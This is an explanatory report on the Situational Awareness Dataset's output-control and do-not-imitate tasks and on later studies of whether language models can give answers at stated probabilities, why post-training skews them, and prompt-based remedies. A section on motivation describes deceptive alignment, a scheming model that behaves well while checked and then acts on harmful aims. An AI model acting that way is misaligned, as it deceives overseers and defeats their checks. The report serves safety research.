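# Can language models deliberately depart from their default outputs?

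## What did the two tasks ask, and why were they hard?

Developers train a large language model to predict what comes next in an enormous number of documents. By default, it therefore writes what a similar document would probably say, which is usually what users want. In 2024, a group of researchers published two tests of whether a model can depart from this default when instructed to. In one, the model must produce chosen words at stated probabilities. In the other, it must follow a pattern and then break it in a way that ordinary text almost never would.

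### From scores to words

A model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. If only three tokens were in the running, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. These probabilities are the model's output distribution. (The same term covers the probabilities of whole answers over repeated runs.)

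The model's own computation ends with the distribution. *Heads or Tails* (2025) formally describes a separate sampling function that takes the distribution and a random number and returns one token. That token is added to the text, and the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls how the sampler picks a token. At temperature 1, it follows the model's probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most likely token. The model produces the same distribution whenever it is given the same text, so chance enters only when the sampler picks a token.

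Pre-training on documents produces what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a base model. A base model has learned only to predict text, and it may treat an instruction as another passage to complete, as an example in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune it to imitate examples of good responses, then typically use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.

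### Two tasks in a larger benchmark

Both tasks belong to the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which Laine and colleagues published in 2024 to measure how much a model knows about itself and its circumstances, and whether it can act on that knowledge. SAD has more than 12,000 questions across 16 tasks in seven categories. Some tasks test knowledge of facts, such as whether the model is human, and some test inferences, such as whether a text comes from an evaluation or from real use. The two tasks discussed here are in the anti-imitation category, which tests whether the model can act on what it knows. Each response is scored as right or wrong, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the seven category scores.

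The account of the two tasks below is based on two descriptions of the paper. One is an August 2024 interview with Owain Evans, an AI alignment researcher who worked on SAD. The Cognitive Revolution republished the interview that October in *Leading Indicators of AI Danger*. The other is a set of teaching slides, *The Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) for LLMs*.

The output-control task has 200 questions. In each, the model must choose two random words and give them stated probabilities of being its next word, such as 70% and 30%. The grader compares the model's output distribution with the requested one. The request is weird, as Evans says, because someone who asks for the capital of France wants one answer. But he argues that the best models of the time had been trained on enough text about language models to have learned that these models assign probabilities to tokens. The task tests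 whether a model can act on that abstract knowledge.

For a 70/30 split between two words, the first word's logit must be about 0.85 higher than the second's (the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3), and every other word's logit must be far lower than both. The gap has to be large because the other words' probabilities add up. If a thousand other words each had a logit five points below the first word's, each would be about 150 times less likely than the first word, but together they would take more than four-fifths of the probability.

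The slides relate the output control task to SAD's introspection tasks. Training teaches a model to map inputs to outputs, but nobody specifies the internal states it passes through in between. The introspection tasks require a model to report on such a state, while output control requires it to follow an instruction about one. The model must settle on two words and concentrate the probability on them before it answers.

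The do-not-imitate task has 112 questions, built on material such as number sequences and famous quotations. The model must follow a pattern for a set number of steps and then continue it in an unlikely way. In an invented example, the model might have to write out the months of the year three times and then produce something that no ordinary document would have there. An answer passes only if a base model gives the deviation a low probability. A base model suits this role because it is the nearest thing there is to a record of how text usually continues. A familiar kind of surprise, the kind writers use to seem random, would presumably fail.

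The task is hard because a long run of a simple pattern makes a model very likely to continue it. Nearly every document in the training data that contains such a run continues it. Evans compares the task to withholding copyrighted text, where an assistant could recite the next paragraph of a book but stops. Developers train assistants on many examples of stopping, but he assumes that no one had trained the models on this task, so they would have had only the instruction to guide them.

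### Why copying correct answers fails

What imitation gets wrong is fairly obvious for the broken pattern but less so for output control. Evans argues that even a model that does the task perfectly prints only one word, because the sampler draws only one, so no transcript shows a 70/30 split. Many correct transcripts together give a long list of different words, since the word pairs differ from one transcript to the next. A model that learns to imitate this list therefore learns to spread its probability over all the words on it.

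A hypothetical example shows why imitation fails at this task. Suppose a thousand models each do the task perfectly, each with its own pair of words, and no word appears in two pairs. Next-token training rewards a learner for matching the frequencies in its data, so a learner that imitated these models perfectly would put 0.07% probability on each model's first word and 0.03% on its second. Any one pair would get 0.1% in total, but the task requires 100%. The learner would fail almost completely even though every example in its data was correct. Evans likens the construction to diagonalisation, the technique behind Gödel's theorem, in which one defines an object so that it must differ from whatever a given procedure (here, imitation) produces.

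An earlier forum post, *LM Situational Awareness, Evaluation Proposal*, proposed a similar test and attributed the difficulty to training. When the next token is uncertain, a predictor keeps its errors small by spreading probability across the plausible tokens, so every model learns to do this. Following the instruction means not doing it. The post also notes that reinforcement learning could reward the concentrated answer directly. The argument therefore shows that imitating transcripts won't teach the skill, but leaves open whether some other training would.

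The argument also depends on the model choosing the words. If the prompt instead asked for "river" 70% of the time and "candle" 30% of the time, seven out of ten correct transcripts would say "river" and the other three would say "candle". A model that imitated those transcripts perfectly would produce the right words in the right proportions. It would still need suitable examples to learn from, and it would have to generalize to new words and percentages, but imitation could work in principle.

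The post acknowledges a similar case, citing research from Anthropic in which models, when asked, matched their use of pronouns to the statistics of a dataset. It says the human-like answer and the situationally aware answer are probably the same there. The same is true of any test with named options, including most of the later experiments on stated probabilities. Such tests can show whether a model follows a numerical instruction, but not that it has overridden imitation.

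Even when the model chooses its own words, the argument holds only if the transcripts are varied. If nearly everyone who is asked for a random word gives one of the same few, a model that copies the transcripts will also favour those few, and the task becomes easier. Letting the model write out its two words before answering would also change the task, because within that run the words would already be in its context, as if the prompt had named them.

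The instruction is also slightly perverse. A person told to pick two random words would pick a new pair each time, and over many repetitions would produce the wide spread that counts as failure. To succeed, a language model has to settle on the same arbitrary pair every time it gets the same prompt, and leave the randomness to the sampler.

A commenter on the post objected that the test checks only whether something has a good random number generator. The commenter wrote that anyone with a dictionary and a website that produces random numbers could pass, and that a superintelligence that preferred to answer deterministically would fail. The reply was that models already have the machinery for randomness, and that the test concerns whether they can follow an instruction that conflicts with a learned rule. The reply seems right on this narrow point, because a model needs no source of randomness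 when a grader reads its probabilities directly. The objection is stronger when a model must produce random-looking behaviour over many tokens of its own writing.

### How wrong is a wrong distribution?

SAD marks each response right or wrong. To illustrate how misses can be compared, this report uses total variation distance, a common measure that is not part of SAD's scoring. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities for each possible answer, or ½ Σ |*p* − *q*| for a target *p* and an output *q*. Identical distributions score 0, and distributions with no overlap score 1.

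Against a 70/30 target, a model that always gives the first word is 0.3 too high on the first word and 0.3 too low on the second. Its score is half the sum of these errors, or 0.3. The same model scores 0.5 against a 50/50 target and 0.1 against a 90/10 target. The table also includes two other invented models, with the same three targets. One always splits its probability evenly between the two words. The other keeps the right ratio between them but gives half of its probability to other words.

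| Target | Always the first word | Always an even split | Right ratio, half leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 70/30 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 90/10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A model can get within 0.1 of the 90/10 target by ignoring the instruction, so a score has to be read alongside the target and the score a lazy strategy would get. The last column matters for SAD because leaking is the failure to expect if Evans's argument is right. A model that understands the ratio perfectly but leaks can land further from a 70/30 target than one that only repeats a single word.

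### What the models of 2024 did

Evans reports in the interview that models tended to produce a broader distribution than the instructions asked for. That fits his argument but doesn't prove that imitation was the cause, since a model that took "random" literally would show the same spread. GPT-4 had also failed in an informal trial described in the forum post, run at temperature 1 with about ten draws per response. That is too few to measure a distribution but enough to notice that one is far too wide.

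The best overall score on SAD in the original paper was 54%, from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Evans put the achievable score at around 90%, because people who tried some of the tasks also made mistakes. His team later found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than Opus. He also said that models scored little above chance on a handful of the hardest tasks. He didn't name those tasks in that remark, but the anti-imitation tasks are a natural guess.

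The overall score can't show whether a model can do anti-imitation tasks, because they are only one of seven equally weighted categories. A model that failed them completely and answered everything else perfectly would still score 86%. All of these results also come from systems that are now several generations old. Evans saw the best score rising by about ten points a year and thought it might saturate in roughly three years, perhaps sooner.

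### What success would mean

The two tasks were motivated by a worry about deception. In the scenario that researchers call deceptive alignment, or scheming, a model with harmful aims behaves well while its developers are checking and acts on those aims once it has the chance. Evans points out that this last step would be odd for a system that learns from examples. After giving helpful answers in perhaps millions of training cases, the model would have to suppress that tendency and do something it had never done before. The two tasks try to isolate one component of the deception, acting against a trained habit, in a harmless form.

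In SAD the user asks for the unusual behaviour, whereas a scheming model would have to start it unprompted and for its own reasons. A pass would show that a model can behave this way on request, but not that it is inclined to. Evans claims no more than this. He was unsure what even a 90% score on the whole benchmark would imply, and wanted any such result to prompt questions about how the model achieved it, including whether it had memorised answers or been specially trained.

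The slides suggest asking whether self-awareness is necessary for each SAD task, and whether it is sufficient. It hardly seems necessary for do-not-imitate. A person needs a feel for what is normal to break a pattern with something bizarre, but doesn't need a theory of what kind of thing they are. The case for necessity is stronger for output control, because the instruction makes little sense to anything that doesn't produce its words from a distribution. Even so, a model with enough direct training on the task could learn to do it without understanding anything about itself. Nor is self-awareness sufficient for either task, since a model could describe its logits flawlessly and be unable to control them. Similarly, the forum post's author considered the ability probably not necessary for situational awareness, so a failure wouldn't show that a model lacks it.

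Research on introspection faces the same problem. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) sets a strict standard, requiring a model's answers about language to predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a near-identical model. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a looser standard and accept a model's correct inference of its own temperature setting as a minimal case of introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) challenges claims of introspection with experiments in which a simple classifier that saw only the model's input representations did as well as the model's self-reports. Although these studies test self-reports rather than output control, they are a good reason not to infer self-knowledge when a model passes an output-control task.

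Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) also urge caution about SAD as a whole. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, they reviewed 19 studies and marked SAD "proceed with caution" on all three of their measures: whether it tests the intended property, whether it covers the property's full scope, and whether its results carry over to real use. They note that SAD scores correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, so SAD may partly measure general ability.

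Newer models could in principle be tested on the same two tasks, but the most convenient version of the benchmark, Inspect Evals' *SAD*, leaves them out. It is part of the UK AI Security Institute's library of ready-made evaluations and covers 5 of the 16 tasks, all multiple choice. The results published with it, from December 2025, come from two Claude 3 models, which were run to check that the new code reproduces the old scores. Evidence on how well later models can match a stated probability or avoid an unwelcome pattern has to come from experiments that other researchers designed for other purposes.

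## Can models give answers at stated probabilities?

In early 2024, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came fairly close to giving answers at stated probabilities. *Simple distribution approximation*, a forum post, describes a test in which a model was told to expect 100 independent queries, to answer each with only the letter A or B, and to make a stated percentage of the answers A, such as 80%. This is independent sampling, which means the model can't keep count because it doesn't see its answers to the other queries.

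The prompt ended with the opening words of the reply, "For this query, I choose (", so the next token had to be the letter. The experimenters set the temperature to 1 and first drew 100 answers for each target. They then read the probabilities of the five most likely tokens directly, which was more exact. For both models, the probability of A rose with the requested percentage and roughly matched it. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and very little probability went to other tokens.

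In one variant, the experimenters told the model the number of each query, so a model could score perfectly by answering A on queries 1 to 80 and B on the rest. This variant failed because neither model came up with the same plan every time, even at temperature 0. SAD's output-control task also requires a model to make the same arbitrary choice in every run.

The post suggests that the training data may contain sequences of two letters mixed in a stated ratio. If so, a model may be able to pass this test by imitation, since the prompt names the options. The post also mentions a vague S-shape in the plotted results. This curve is far more extreme in later models.

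### From a slope to a step

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with probability *p* and "0" otherwise. They made 100 separate calls for each value of *p* and recorded the share of ones. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a "1" 45% of the time, it answered "1" in 2% of calls. Chance can't explain a gap that large, because the standard error for 100 calls at 45% is about five percentage points.

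If a model followed the instruction, a plot of the observed share against the requested one would be a diagonal line. Gemini's plot was a step that stayed near zero for targets below 50%, then jumped to near 100% and stayed there. The other seven models in the comparison showed the same step between 45% and 55%. The follow-up experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.

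Yang and Zhang measure how closely the observed curve resembles a step by multiplying the area between the curve and the diagonal by four. A perfect step scores 1 and a perfect match with the diagonal scores 0. With only two possible answers, the total variation distance is the gap between the requested share and the observed one, so the score is four times the average distance over all targets. The score has to be read alongside the curve, because a model that ignored the instruction and always split its answers evenly would also score 1.

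The instruction did affect the models' answers, however. When asked to say "sun" 50% of the time and "moon" otherwise, Gemini 2.5 Pro said "sun" about 98% of the time. When the requested share of "sun" was lowered to 49%, it never said "sun".

Context didn't help either. In one prompt, a fragment of genetic material matched two genes equally well, and earlier counts implied that the model should assign it to gene A 40% of the time. All five models calculated the 40% but almost never chose gene A.

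When models are given two named answers, they put too much probability on one of them. Evans described the opposite error on SAD, where models chose their own words and spread their probability too widely.

The 2024 and 2025 experiments differ in at least three ways that could explain their conflicting results. The 2025 experiments used newer models, those models may have reasoned in writing before they answered, and the prompts described the task differently.

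### The age of the models

The newer models don't seem to be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o did badly on a similar task. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) tested twelve models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, on prompts that implied the probabilities instead of stating them. In one prompt, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and the model must supply the colour of the marble he grabs. The right probability for red is 99/197, or just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

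The marble problems belonged to a set of 165,000 similar problems. The researchers scored each model by the Wasserstein distance between its probabilities and the correct ones, where lower is better. Always choosing the more numerous colour scored 0.47. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.42, GPT-4o 0.40 and GPT-3.5, the best of the twelve models, 0.30. A crude rule that always puts 70% on the more numerous colour scored 0.15, better than every model.

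All four OpenAI models put essentially all their probability on the two colours but divided it badly between them. Word order also affected the split. When the prompt listed purple before white, GPT-4o mini favoured purple in all 100 combinations of numbers. When the prompt listed white first, it favoured the more numerous colour in 99 of 100.

One could defend "red" as the best single guess about Tommy's marble, and a person completing the sentence might well say it. This defence is weaker for the assistant models, because the researchers told them to match the numbers. Still, the A/B prompt left less room for a best guess, so the marble results don't contradict the 2024 test. They do show that models of that period could already be badly overconfident on a related task.

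Calibration hasn't steadily improved or worsened in newer models. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), a follow-up from Kensho, tested each model on 10,000 new problems, with reasoning switched off for the GPT-5 models. GPT-5.2 always picked the larger number, while GPT-4.1 mini almost always picked whichever colour came first. GPT-5.1 behaved quite differently from GPT-5.2, although the two are closely related. The older GPT-4o was the best calibrated of the group. A model's age seems to matter less than the details of its training.

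### Reasoning before the answer

When a model reasons before answering, the token probabilities at its answer depend on the reasoning already written, so they can differ from how often the model gives each answer across runs. Suppose a model is told to say "river" 70% of the time and "candle" 30% of the time, and its written reasoning settles on "river" in 70% of runs and "candle" in the rest. The model follows the instruction perfectly, but by the time it answers, the chosen word is already in the text and the probability of repeating it is close to 100%. The randomness comes from sampling the reasoning tokens earlier in the run.

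The probability of an answer *a* is Σ P(*t*) × P(*a* | *t*), summed over every reasoning trace *t* that the model might write. Reading the token probabilities after one trace gives P(*a* | *t*) for that trace alone and does not measure how often the other traces would occur. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, therefore rely mainly on counts of final answers over many runs. They read token probabilities only with reasoning off. In that setting, OLMo 3 7B Think, a small open model, put 69% on the digit 3 when asked for a random digit.

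The 2024 test avoided the problem because the letter was the first token the model produced. Yang and Zhang counted answers, which is also sound, but they don't state their reasoning settings. Raising Gemini's temperature to 2 left the step unchanged in their test, although temperature 2 halves the gaps between logits. A model that gave an answer 99.7% of the time at temperature 1 would give it only about 95% of the time at temperature 2. Either Gemini's gaps were much wider than in this example, or written reasoning had settled the answer before the last token.

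Foster (2026) tested the effect of reasoning most directly in *Do Language Models Mix?*. He gave three open models nine stated probabilities, from 1% to 99%, with reasoning off and on. For each probability, he varied the letters and their order and collected 480 answers per model. A model that always gave the likelier answer, and split its answers evenly at 50%, would miss by an average of 15.4 percentage points across the nine probabilities.

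With reasoning off, Qwen3.8 27B missed the target probabilities by 9.1 points, so it partly tracked them. With reasoning on, it missed by 18.4 points and gave the more likely answer in all 3,840 replies where the targets were unequal. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning gave the less likely answer 1,450 times without reasoning and 46 times with it. Its answers without reasoning were still inaccurate, giving a letter 56% of the time when the target was 1%.

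Gemma 4 31B doesn't fit the explanation. It gave the likelier answer every time with reasoning on, and in all 23,040 of its immediate answers to unequal targets, which covered several temperatures. Reasoning can turn partial success at matching the targets into always giving the likelier answer, but some models do this without reasoning.

Foster also tested three commercial models with reasoning turned on. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always gave the more likely answer, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. The failure that Yang and Zhang found in 2025 therefore still occurs in these newer models.

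Reasoning doesn't always make things worse. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) measured how well five models followed stated probabilities before they tried a remedy. On an unequal choice between two options, GPT-4o scored exactly what a model would get by always giving the likelier answer to a 70/30 target. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did best of the five, but its score was only slightly better, roughly what a model would get by giving the likelier answer 96% of the time. At an even split, it did worse than GPT-4o. Gu and colleagues also found that switching reasoning off could increase bias. Without reasoning, Qwen3 answered 42 every time they asked for a random number from 1 to 100.

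Reasoning plausibly has two effects. The many extra tokens sampled before the answer can add some variety when no option stands out. When one option is likelier, the model can use its reasoning to justify that option, which makes it even more likely to choose it. Foster's data fit the second effect, but nobody has shown that this is what happens inside the models.

### The wording of the request

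The A/B prompt told the model about the other queries and set a target for the whole group of answers, while Yang and Zhang asked for one answer with a given probability. A request for a single answer encourages a model to give the more likely option as its best answer. A target for the group makes it clearer that the less likely option has to appear sometimes.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The 2024 post reports that results varied substantially with the prompt. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) tested a smaller change, adding words such as "fair" or "uniformly at random" to descriptions of chance events. The added words moved GPT-4.1's probabilities slightly closer to the correct values, but they remained far off. Neither result shows what the older wording would do for a newer model. None of these studies ran the obvious experiment of giving the 2024 prompt to current models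 with reasoning off and then on.

The order of the options can also hide a failure. At a 50% target, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the letter that Foster had named in the instruction 35% of the time when the prompt listed it first and 67% of the time when the prompt listed it second. These biases happened to cancel out, so the overall rate was 51%. Someone who checked only the overall rate would have concluded that the model had succeeded, though testing either order alone would have shown a clear bias.

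Gu and colleagues found a similar effect with longer lists. When they asked for a random choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", the model favoured "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front, it favoured "left" and "right". The third item in each list was among the favourites, which suggests that position mattered more than the word.

### Larger sampling tests

Choosing between two named letters is about the easiest form of the task. Gu and colleagues also asked models for random digits, random decimals between 0 and 1, and numbers from a normal distribution (the bell curve). They made 1,024 independent calls for each distribution and compared the answers with the target distribution.

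For digits, they used a chi-square test. A fair source would produce each digit about 102 times in 1,024 calls. For each digit, the test squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count. It then adds up the results. A fair source would give a total above about 17 less than 5% of the time. If a model gave 154 sevens, that digit alone would add 26 to the total.

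The test is therefore strict enough that a model could fail it with a bias few users would notice. The models here failed by a much wider margin. The *p*-value is the probability that a fair source would stray at least as far from the target as the model did. For digits, it was below 10⁻³⁰⁰ for Qwen3-8B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and about 10⁻²³⁵ for Qwen3-32B. Even the best result in the main comparison, Gemini 3 Pro on the normal distribution, had a *p*-value of about 10⁻⁴². The models still failed when the temperature and other sampler settings were changed.

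In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for 1,000 samples from each of 15 distributions. When a model wrote all 1,000 numbers in one reply, it could see its earlier answers and partly correct for them, and the median model passed 7% of the statistical tests. When each number came from a separate call, 10 of the 11 models passed none.

That headline result includes some very demanding requests. Few people could produce a number from an F-distribution on demand, and a model that fails to do so might still manage a 70/30 choice. One of the 15 distributions was such a choice, a 1 with probability 0.7 and a 0 otherwise, and it is the closest match to the A/B test. A model that always answered 1 would be about 0.3 from the target.

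| Distance from the 70/30 target | Models in independent calls |
|---|---|
| 0.31–0.32 | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, GPT-OSS |
| 0.27–0.29 | Qwen3, Mistral Small 3.2 |
| 0.12–0.18 | DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 |
| 0.02 | Llama 4 Scout |

As Yang and Zhang would predict, six models gave the likelier answer nearly every time. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 came much closer to the target, and Llama 4 Scout passed, the only pass among the 165 combinations of model and distribution in independent calls. So the step is common but not universal, and an ordinary prompt can sometimes get the right proportions from a model released after the 2024 test. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) also reports that recent frontier models can be well calibrated at low stated rates.

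### When an opponent can see the pattern

A skewed choice matters most when someone else can exploit it. Gu and colleagues cast the model as a security agent that inspects one of four servers on each request, and told it to choose each server with equal probability. An attacker who has watched the agent for long enough attacks the server it inspects least. If the agent inspects that server with probability *m*, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − *m*. The agent's best strategy is to inspect each server a quarter of the time, which limits the attacker's success rate to 75%.

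Over 1,024 independent calls, Gemini 3 Flash's choices would have let the attacker succeed 96.6% of the time, compared with 99.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These last two models would stop about one attack in a thousand, whereas a perfect agent would stop one in four. Gemini 3.1 Pro directed 70% of its inspections to server C and nearly all the rest to server B.

The researchers calculated these rates from the models' choices and did not run a live attack. A real attacker would need time to learn the pattern, and might never see which servers the agent inspects. But the attacker wouldn't need to know the exact frequencies, since it would be enough to notice that the agent almost never inspects server A.

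## Why do models miss the target, and what helps?

A model could fail to match a stated probability because it doesn't understand the distribution, has no usable randomness, or has had its answers concentrated on a few options by post-training. Misunderstanding is the easiest to rule out, at least for simple distributions.

### Do models understand the distribution?

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, compared how well a model judges coin flips with how well it produces them. A program generated 100 flips for each of 11 coins, whose probability of a "1" ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The researchers then asked Llama 3.1 70B whether each set of flips came from a coin with a given probability. The model was good at rejecting wrong probabilities. It sometimes rejected the right one too, but a fair coin can easily give 48 ones in 100 flips, which looks like a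 48% coin.

Next they asked the same model for the flips, one per call, and had it judge the results in the same way. Except at probabilities of 0 and 1, it accepted the right probability much less often than before, and its mistakes showed that the flips contained too many ones. This difference between recognising a distribution and producing answers that follow it is the knowledge-sampling gap. The comparison is a little unfair, since a judge can count the ones in a list while a model producing a single flip has nothing to count. But it does show that a model can recognise flips from a 70% coin and still fail to produce ones at that rate.

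The prompt's wording also mattered. When the prompt gave only the probability of a "1", Llama missed the target by an average of 25 percentage points over 101 probabilities, about as much as if it had always given the more likely answer. When the prompt gave the probabilities of both outcomes, the average miss fell to 12 points. Both prompts describe the same coin, so the difference probably doesn't come from a failure to understand the coin. The best wording varied from model to model, so better wording isn't a dependable fix.

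### Can models use randomness when they get it?

Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked the model to use it. In one example, the number was about 0.639 and the model had to choose from seven colours. It multiplied 0.639 by 7, rounded 4.47 down to 4 and took the fifth colour, purple, because the list was numbered from zero. For a 70/30 choice between "river" and "candle", the model would only have to check whether the number was below 0.7, then say "river" if it was and "candle" if it wasn't.

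Models that fail badly at choosing a random digit can do well when they calculate it from a supplied number. Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more parameters passed the statistical test for random digits this way. All four sizes that passed had the same *p*-value, 0.23, presumably because they did the same calculation correctly and got the same digits. Numbers from a bell curve need a harder formula, and only the models with 8 billion or more parameters passed the test for those.

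So these models can carry out the procedure but lack a random input. The sampler does supply some randomness by making a random draw at every token, but the draw hardly matters if the model puts 99% of its probability on one answer. Comparisons with base models suggest that post-training is a large part of why the probabilities are so lopsided.

### What post-training does to the answers

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked the Llama 3.1 base model and four post-trained versions of it for a random integer from 0 to 10. They collected 1,500 valid answers from each, at two model sizes. The base model's answers were spread fairly evenly. The post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, and their answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base model's. Seven was also the base model's most common answer, so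 post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing bias, one that people share.

The difference affected results in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that could read the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Meta's post-trained version won 17% and lost 67%. A perfectly random player would win and lose equally often on average, so the base model was also exploitable, though less than the post-trained one.

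The models' output probabilities show the same pattern. Gu and colleagues asked models for a random digit with reasoning switched off and measured the probabilities for the first token. The post-trained Qwen3-8B put 66% on one digit and 31% on another, leaving about 3% for the other eight. Its base model gave each digit between 5% and 13.5%. The total variation distance from a uniform distribution was about 0.77 for the post-trained model and 0.12 for the base model. For the Olmo 3 pair, the distances were about 0.65 and 0.11.

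These results don't show that base models can control their distributions. Both experiments asked for an even spread over numbers, and a model that had only learned how varied such numbers are in its training documents would do fairly well. Asking for a 70/30 split would better test whether a base model follows the instruction, but neither experiment included one.

Post-training has several stages, and the loss of diversity doesn't always come from the same one. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of Olmo 3 7B from a common base model. They generated 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

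| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | Training on preferred responses | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from reasoning examples written by only two other models, and it lost most of its diversity during that training. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model but then trained on examples from more sources, which restored some of the diversity. Turning off Think's written reasoning didn't bring its diversity back.

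In the Llama comparison, by contrast, the version that was only fine-tuned on examples stayed closest to the base model when asked for a single number. Karouzos and colleagues argue that the effect of fine-tuning depends on how varied the examples are, which would make the two results compatible. However, they measured the variety of ordinary responses, and a model that writes varied stories could still be unable to follow a 70/30 instruction.

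### Why rewards can favour a single answer

There is a simple mathematical reason why reinforcement learning might produce this behaviour. Suppose a model says "river" with probability *q* and "candle" otherwise, and a grader scores one answer at a time. If the two words earn average rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the expected reward is

*q* *r*₁ + (1 − *q*) *r*₂ = *r*₂ + *q* (*r*₁ − *r*₂).

This is a straight line in *q*. If "river" earns more, the reward is highest at *q* = 1, and if "candle" earns more, it is highest at *q* = 0. If they earn the same, the line is flat and every value of *q* is equally good. The reward is therefore never highest at 0.7 alone.

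A grader could draw its own answer from the 70/30 distribution and give one point for a match. A model that follows the instruction would match with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58, while a model that always says "river" would match with probability 0.7. Training on this reward would therefore push the model towards always giving the likelier answer, which is the step that Yang and Zhang found.

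Next-token training favors matching the proportions in the training examples. If 70% of the examples say "river" and the model gives that word probability *q*, the average loss is −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*), which is lowest at *q* = 0.7.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which prevents a complete collapse. With a penalty of strength β, the best odds for "river" are the starting odds multiplied by *e* to the power (*r*₁ − *r*₂)/β. If the odds start out even, *r*₁ − *r*₂ is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the model should say "river" 98% of the time, which is still well above the 70% target.

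This explanation hasn't been shown to be the cause, since none of these experiments changed the reward to see whether the sampling changed with it. The Olmo results also complicate it. The RL-Zero version, which was trained with reinforcement learning but not fine-tuned on examples, kept 93% of its diversity. That could be the flat case, in which many different correct responses earn the same reward. But the Think version's largest loss of diversity came from imitating examples, which the derivation doesn't cover.

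A different reward could in principle fix the problem. If the grader scored a large batch of answers together and penalised the squared gap between the share of "river" and 0.7, the reward would be highest when the share was 0.7. Researchers have most often tested remedies that change the prompt or the tools around the model without changing its training.

### Writing a random string first

Misaki and Akiba tell the model to write a random-looking string and then compute its choice from the string. They call this String Seed of Thought. The prompt doesn't specify the computation, but models often add up the characters' numerical codes and take the remainder after division.

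For a 70/30 choice between "river" and "candle", the model could write a string, add up its character codes and divide the total by 10. It would say "river" if the remainder is 0 to 6 and "candle" if it is 7 to 9. For example, the standard character codes for "q7Zm2K" are 113, 55, 90, 109, 50 and 75, which add up to 492. The remainder is 2, so the answer is "river". If the last character had been "P" (code 80), the total would have been 497 and the answer "candle".

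The method works because small biases in the characters partly cancel out in the sum. If each character independently has an odd code 60% of the time, the sum of four codes is odd with a probability within 0.1 percentage points of 50%. The researchers prove a more general result, in which the error shrinks as the string gets longer.

Five models simulated flips of a coin that should land heads 30% of the time and tails 70%. The table shows the average total variation distance from the target over ten sets of 100 answers. Even a random number generator averages about 0.04, because 100 draws rarely split exactly 30 to 70.

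| Model | Ordinary prompt | Random string first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| o4-mini | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

The gains from using a string are large, but a weak model can get worse. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B both moved further from an even split between two options when they used one. Results also depend on the string's length. On a harder choice among nine options, DeepSeek-R1 did best with strings of about 24 characters. Much shorter strings contained too little randomness, and the researchers think longer ones led to more arithmetic errors.

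The strings aren't very random either. QwQ-32B began 947 of 1,000 strings with a 7. This does little harm if the model uses the whole string, but in 50 cases it used only the first character. Forty-five of those strings began with 7, and 43 of the 45 answers were "tails".

### Comparing two strings

Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, found similar biases in newer models. They asked six models for random strings drawn from 95 characters. Kimi K2.5 wrote 1,000 strings of 16 characters each and used only 29 of the 95. Their remedy is to have the model write two strings and compare them:

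1. The model writes two 16-character strings and shuffles the characters in each.
2. At each position, it writes 1 if the first string's character has the higher code and 0 otherwise.
3. It reads the 16 digits as a binary number.
4. It divides by 2¹⁶ to get a fraction between 0 and 1.
5. It converts the fraction into the requested kind of answer.

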